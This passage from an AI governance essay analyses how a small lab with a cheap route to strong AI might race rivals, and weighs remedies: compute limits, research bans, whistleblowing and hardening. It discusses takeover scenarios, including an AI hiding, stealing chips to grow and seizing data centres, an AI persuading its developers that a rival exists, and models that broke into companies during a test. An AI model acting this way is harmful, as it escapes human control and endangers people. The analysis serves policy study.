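Tan's model runs in continuous time, but a one-step version shows the mechanism. Let V be the value of deploying first, I the investment it takes, and S what the second developer gets, which Tan puts at about zero. Let D be the loss that each developer suffers in a catastrophe, and p the chance of a catastrophe whoever deploys. A developer can then expect

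(1 − p)V − pD − I from deploying first

(1 − p)S − pD from letting the rival deploy

Because pD appears in both lines, it doesn't affect which option is better for the developer. With V = 100, S = 0, I = 10, p = 0.3 and D = 1,000, deploying is worth −240 and letting the rival deploy is worth −300. The developer therefore deploys, although both it and the rival would be better off if neither deployed, since each would then get zero.

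Tan calls the range of conditions in which this happens the "suicide region", and finds that it widens as D grows. In the one-step version with D = 100, developers deploy at an expected loss for any prize V between about 14 and 57. With D = 1,000, the upper limit rises to 443.

Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which a large enough risk makes mutual restraint stable. Their players decide before a race begins and can still influence whether the other holds back, whereas Tan's players assume that the rival is already accelerating. The models therefore disagree about how likely the rival is to deploy if the first developer waits. In the example, if that probability is q, waiting is worth −300q, and deploying is better only when q is above 0.8.

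The twelve know of no rival, so on these numbers they should wait. That could change if they heard a rumour that another group had found their method, or if an AI system persuaded them that one had. Tan also expects smaller disasters to have little effect on the race, because the prize for winning would remain. This is a reason to doubt titotal's hope that failed AI attacks would make people restrict AI severely, unless governments could impose the restrictions on all competitors at once.

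Tan proposes to change the payoffs directly by making the developer that deploys liable for 2D, the combined loss of both players. This would eliminate the suicide region. Twelve people could not pay such a sum, and nobody could collect it after an extinction. Tan replies that liability can still deter a developer, because the developer cannot tell whether a failure would be total or would leave functioning courts.

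The alternative is to share the prize. If the winner in the example gave the other developer 43 per cent of it, deploying first would no longer be worthwhile. But the laboratory cannot sign a sharing agreement with a rival it does not know about.

### The owners of an obedient system

The twelve might also have a system that does exactly what they tell it. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that such people would probably try to disable every other strong AI, even at considerable risk. It reasons that if they did nothing, more groups would get obedient systems capable of improving themselves, and sooner or later somebody would order one to hide, build up its strength and take over. The first to attack would probably win, so each owner would have reason to attack before the others did.

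Such an attempt is known as a pivotal act. According to the essay, it would probably involve breaking into other projects' software and then monitoring everyone to prevent new projects. The essay acknowledges that the owners might lack the nerve and that the attempt could escalate to nuclear war. It also notes that the world has so far survived with nine nuclear powers. The essay's hoped-for alternative is that a few governments with strong AI could agree on a moratorium.

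Paul Christiano objected to plans of this kind in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He argued that the power to stop all other AI projects would also let its holder dictate a new world order, so governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He thought Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how hard it would be for a developer to take over the world covertly and how strongly governments would respond.

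A cheap method of building strong AI would give the twelve more reason to fear rivals and much less chance of eliminating them. Suppose an attack on any one project succeeds 99 per cent of the time. If only five companies can build strong AI, the twelve have a 95 per cent chance of disabling them all. If 10,000 groups can build it, the twelve should expect to miss about a hundred. They would also have to keep watching everyone who owned ten chips.

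### Four remedies and the compute they assume

| Remedy | What it assumes | How its failure would show |
|---|---|---|
| Chip limits and inspection | Strong AI needs many chips in one place | Chips go missing from inventories, or somebody with very few chips gets a remarkable result |
| Limits on research | Regulators can recognise dangerous research, whatever compute it uses | Researchers move abroad, or a productive field goes quiet |
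| Reporting duties and whistleblower protection | Many people know about the system, as they usually do when it needs a lot of compute | Journalists hear about a system before the regulator does |
| Hardening | A newcomer starts with little compute and has to get more | Authorised test attacks keep succeeding |

### Chip limits and inspection

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft by researchers at MIRI, contains the most detailed plan. The United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibited any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, while smaller ones would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility.

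To find existing chips, the coalition would combine supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work, measurements of power use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would at first need ongoing physical access to check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips could do some of this checking.

These limits can be compared with the estimates of what strong AI might take, using the same chip speed as before.

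| Training run | Operations | Treatment under the draft | Time on 16 unmonitored chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes: ten H100s for two weeks | 4 × 10²¹ | Free | 8 days |
| Byrnes: a thousandth of GPT-4 | 2 × 10²² | Monitored | 6 weeks |
| One human lifetime | 3 × 10²³ | Monitored | 21 months |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | Prohibited | 114 years |
| Greenblatt: a thousand lifetimes | 3 × 10²⁶ | Prohibited | 1,700 years |

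If Greenblatt is right about the first working version, the agreement would stop a small group almost completely. If Byrnes is right, the twelve could train their system legally, because a run of 4 × 10²¹ operations needs no approval. They would only have to keep their 64 chips in a facility monitored by inspectors. They could also cut back to 16 chips and exceed 10²² operations in about three weeks without being monitored.

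Existing AI laws would not affect the laboratory. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 applies to frontier models trained with more than 10²⁶. The laboratory would need more than 14 years to reach even the lower figure.

The draft is designed mainly for today's technology. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the danger as somebody building superhuman AI "using present methods". Scher and colleagues accept that new methods could make the agreement less effective, and that models trained at the limit will become more capable as algorithms and data improve. If the compute needed for a given performance kept halving every eight months, a training run of 10²⁴ operations two years from now would match one of 8 × 10²⁴ today, which is twice the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1.

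Scher and colleagues also acknowledge the drawbacks of their proposal. The world would go without useful AI, possibly for decades, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspectors might leak secrets, industry and financial markets would lose money, and some governments might abuse their new powers. They think the risk of extinction justifies all this, but concede that the political will does not yet exist. A partial version would gain little time. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by only those two countries would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did.

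### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. In principle, the ban could apply to the laboratory however few chips it had. But someone would have to judge its work dangerous during the long period when it produced nothing of value.

Byrnes thinks regulation of toy models and the papers about them is too unlikely to be worth discussing. The United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, but it spread anyway, and a court later struck down the restrictions as unconstitutional. He also points out that campaigns against AI concentrate on LLMs, which lets people working on alternatives present themselves as allies. They describe their research as work on "controllability" or "robustness", usually sincerely, and he expects regulators to believe them.

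A ban broad enough to cover an unknown learning method would also cover a lot of neuroscience, and probably some of the research needed to make such a method safe. A ban on publication alone would be narrower and might slow the twelve, who depend on other people's papers. But it would also hide their progress and make a second group less likely to find the idea soon after them. That could lengthen the first system's lead, which helps only if the first group is careful.

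### Reporting duties and whistleblowers

A large company has many people who might report a hidden system. Suppose 3,000 employees know about one, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is then 95 per cent. If each of the twelve people at the small laboratory were twenty times as likely to report, the chance would be only about 22 per cent a year, and 2 per cent in the month of the jump. The twelve may also own shares in the laboratory, and they may not know whom to call.

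Protecting whistleblowers requires little more than a regulator who can receive secret technical evidence and a law that stops employers from punishing the people who supply it. The Axios story suggests that large companies leak even without much protection for whistleblowers, although employees' fears are a poor substitute for test results.

Reporting duties are a heavier burden because they expose trade secrets. A useful rule would require a large company to tell a regulator promptly when an internal model was well ahead of its public ones, and to let reviewers see what it withheld from everyone else. The company could still choose favourable tests, and the regulator might not know which others to request. If the report leaked, competitors would learn that the company was far ahead and think it more likely to deploy soon. In Tan's model, that belief leads them to deploy first. Tan expects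 verification to slow a race during development but to make its last stage less stable.

Requiring chip rental companies to report sudden growth in a customer's use, as well as large accounts, could help governments notice smaller customers. It would not reveal the laboratory until the laboratory's spending on rented chips rose. Governments could also tell small groups in advance how to test an unexpectedly strong system in isolation and whom to inform, though this would only help with groups that wanted guidance. Byrnes wants people to prepare such test procedures before the new paradigm seems relevant, because there may be no time afterwards.

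### Leaving a newcomer less to exploit

Hardening does not require anyone to find the laboratory. Christiano offered it as part of an alternative to the pivotal act, a single act meant to save the world. In his proposal, well-behaved AI systems would use up the "free energy", or unexploited opportunities, that a hostile system needs to grow. They would also advance alignment research and demonstrate the danger of misaligned AI.

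Better security and higher chip prices would delay the laboratory's system because it starts with so few chips. If it increased its supply by 50 per cent a week, through theft or purchase, it would go from 64 chips to 1.7 million, OpenAI's supply at the end of 2025, in about 25 weeks. If security and prices cut that growth to 25 per cent a week, it would need about 46 weeks.

But ordinary competition removes only the legal opportunities. A system that breaks the law could also threaten people with a biological weapon, and competition would not remove that opportunity. Governments would have to do so in other ways, such as stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment, which takes longer and costs more than repairing software.

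Byrnes doubts that weaker systems could keep up with a superintelligence, but he also has a more basic objection. He expects an AI to use whatever power it gains to gain more, since stealing some chips makes it better at stealing others. He also considers an AI that quickly secures or destroys every vulnerable data centre and then deletes itself. This might leave a newcomer with very little, but for a time the first AI would itself have held the kind of decisive strategic advantage that people wanted to prevent.

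His objection is convincing for a jump as large as the one he expects. For a smaller jump, hardening should at least provide more time, and most of the work would be worth doing anyway to defend against ordinary criminals. Much of it remains to be done, since models in 2026 broke into real companies while they were supposed to be taking a test. The extra 21 weeks in the example would help only if somebody investigated the thefts, and the system would need to steal just 16 chips in the first week.
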